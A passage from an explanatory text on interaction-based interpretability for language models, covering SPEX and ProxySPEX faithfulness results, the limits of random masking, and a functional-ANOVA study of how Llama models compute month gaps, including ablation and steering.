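Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question sets about written passages, DROP and HotpotQA. They measured faithfulness, the share of variance in the model's output that an explanation predicts on new random masks. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores individual features and, where feasible, with a model of all feature pairs.

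| Task and input length | SPEX | Best single-feature method | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

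The single-feature column shows how close these models are to additive. No additive explanation can explain more of the variance than the main effects do, so the average of 62% for reviews of 256 to 511 words is a lower bound on the main effects' share. SPEX explained 76% with about 100 terms, fewer than the number of words. Fitting all pairs worked about as well as SPEX on short inputs, but SPEX can also handle long ones. SHAP often scored below zero, but it is a poor baseline here because its attributions are designed to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict outputs under random masks.

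Each HotpotQA question comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer it. SPEX's strongest interactions recovered more of these sentences than two indices limited to three-way interactions. In one 128-sentence passage, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the labels are a flat list, while SPEX returns interactions. The match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly described how the model combined them.

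A more direct check uses a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The puzzle ends with a remark that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, which should make the right answer easier. SPEX gave many words in that remark negative scores, while SHAP gave several of them positive scores. Deleting the remark raised accuracy to 20.8%, as the SPEX scores suggested.

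### ProxySPEX: fewer model runs

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. If three words have a strong joint effect, some pairs of those words should too.

The formal definition guarantees that any two features within a larger interaction also interact. Their pairwise ANOVA term can still be zero, as in the product of three centred features, so its size has to be measured by experiment. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that when they removed one feature from a strong interaction, the smaller set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. They identified the interactions with SPEX, so the result may not reflect those that SPEX tends to overlook.

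ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Mask random halves of the input, on average, and record the model's outputs.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because each split builds on earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
4. If it improves predictions, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs.

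For an input with 256 features, the experiments used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, while the standard version of SPEX would need 35,328. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three and five times faster, respectively, partly because fitting the trees takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, a linear regression that scores each feature separately. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often failed to beat the lasso.

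The trees performed worse on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions, with no smaller interactions among the same features. Butler and colleagues warn that when the trees predict the model's output badly, the interactions may not represent how the model works. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and a list of 200 terms is not a simple explanation.

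Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. An attention head is the same component in every prompt, which avoids the problem of shifting meaning, so the output can be accuracy over many questions. They switched off random subsets of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, measured its accuracy on 120 history questions, and used the results to choose which heads to remove. On the remaining questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with the lasso, so interactions between heads carried useful information. These interactions were stronger in the later layers.

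### Explanations based on half-blank text

Random masks remove about half of the words. For a 300-word review, nearly every mask leaves between 120 and 180 words, so the faithfulness scores measure predictions for texts that nobody would write. The complete review is only one of 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, so an explanation could score high and still be wrong about it.

As discussed in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, correlated features in tables cause a similar problem. Words depend on their neighbours at least as strongly, so some of the interactions found by masking may be reactions to broken sentences. The placeholder also matters, because Archipelago assumes that blanks take no part in large interactions. This is plausible when a few words are missing, but less so when half of the text is.

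Removing only a few features from the complete input is a more natural test. Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose the features whose removal should change the output most. On all four datasets, the features chosen with ProxySPEX had more influence than those chosen with the lasso. This suggests that the ProxySPEX interactions are informative about the original input too, although the shortened texts still contained placeholders.

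### Concepts varied by design

Another approach is to write prompts in which a few words vary and everything else stays fixed. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts about a conference that lasts from January 13 to March 13. An equally long period starts on May 13, and the model has to complete the prompt with the month in which that period ends, which is July. To do this, it has to work out the gap from the first month (A) to the second (B) and add it to the third (C).

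The three months in each prompt can each take 12 values, which gives 12³ = 1,728 prompts. Arora and colleagues ran them all and repeated the experiment with ten combinations of names, nouns and dates. Every combination of months occurs equally often, so the three months are independent features and functional ANOVA needs no correction for correlation.

They decomposed the model's activation rather than its answer. The activation is the list of numbers that each layer computes at the last word of the prompt, and ANOVA splits this list into a mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction.

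In this design, information about the gap can only be in an interaction. For any fixed A, the gap takes each of its 12 values once as B runs through all 12 months. The average of any function of the gap is therefore the same for every A, so the function has no main effect. By the same argument, a function of the correct answer alone has no main effects or pairwise interactions, only a three-way interaction. An analysis of one word at a time would miss both the gap and the answer.

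In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of the variance due to the interaction between A and B peaked at layer 15. It began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share due to the three-way interaction rose sharply and that interaction became organised by the correct answer. Arora and colleagues plot the interaction shares by layer but do not report the combined share of the main effects, so the study does not give a single figure for how additive the representation is.

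A pattern in the activations may have no influence on the answer. To test this, Arora and colleagues changed the activation at one layer and let the model continue:

| Change to the activation | Interaction between A and B | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove this interaction | Accuracy falls most around layers 15–17 | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 |
| Keep only the mean and this interaction | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 | After layer 17, accuracy exceeds that of the unmodified model |

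Removing the B–C or C–A interaction had little effect, although both were also neatly organised by the gaps between their months. So clear structure in the activations is not evidence that the model uses it. Removing the A–B interaction at layer 15 also prevented the usual rise of the three-way interaction at layer 18, which indicates that the later step depends on the earlier one.

The improvement in the last cell of the table was unexpected. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other components interfere with the calculation in the final layers.

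Steering tests whether the model uses the gap itself. For each gap, the researchers averaged the A–B interaction over all pairs of months with that gap. They then subtracted the average for the true gap from the activation and added the average for a gap, say, four months longer. If the model gets the gap from this interaction, its answer should move from July towards November. This raised the score of the shifted month, most effectively at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, this lost much of its effect, but steering with averages of the three-way interaction worked.

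Arora and colleagues prove that these steering vectors equal the difference between the average activations for two gaps, which is an established way to steer language models. The vectors therefore do not depend on ANOVA, but ANOVA lets researchers identify which interaction the difference comes from and remove that interaction separately.

The A–B interaction also transferred between tasks. Inserting the one from prompts about hours into prompts about months restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the original. The three-way interaction transferred less reliably unless the researchers first aligned the two sets of activations. A pairwise interaction was followed by a three-way one in all seven models tested (3 to 24 billion parameters), though the transition was more gradual in the Gemma models.

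However, someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of months. Using five months instead of three would require 248,832 prompts. The task also has one correct answer, and its features all come from a single cycle. Ordinary requests to a language model have neither property, and they have no obvious list of features to vary.

### Additive networks beyond tables

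The evidence for building networks additively comes mainly from tabular data, where models with pairwise interactions are often nearly as accurate as dense networks. That result may not carry over to text. The month task needs a three-way interaction, and the important words in a long document can appear anywhere, so fixed groups of positions would not capture them.

A possible compromise is to have one network recognise concepts and an additive network combine them. The ANOVA-TPNN experiment on celebrity photographs did this, using attributes such as a beard or lipstick. The attributes have the same meaning in every image, so their main effects and interactions are well defined. But the additive network explains only how the model combines the attributes. The network that recognises them in the pixels is still dense, and as hard to interpret as any other dense network.
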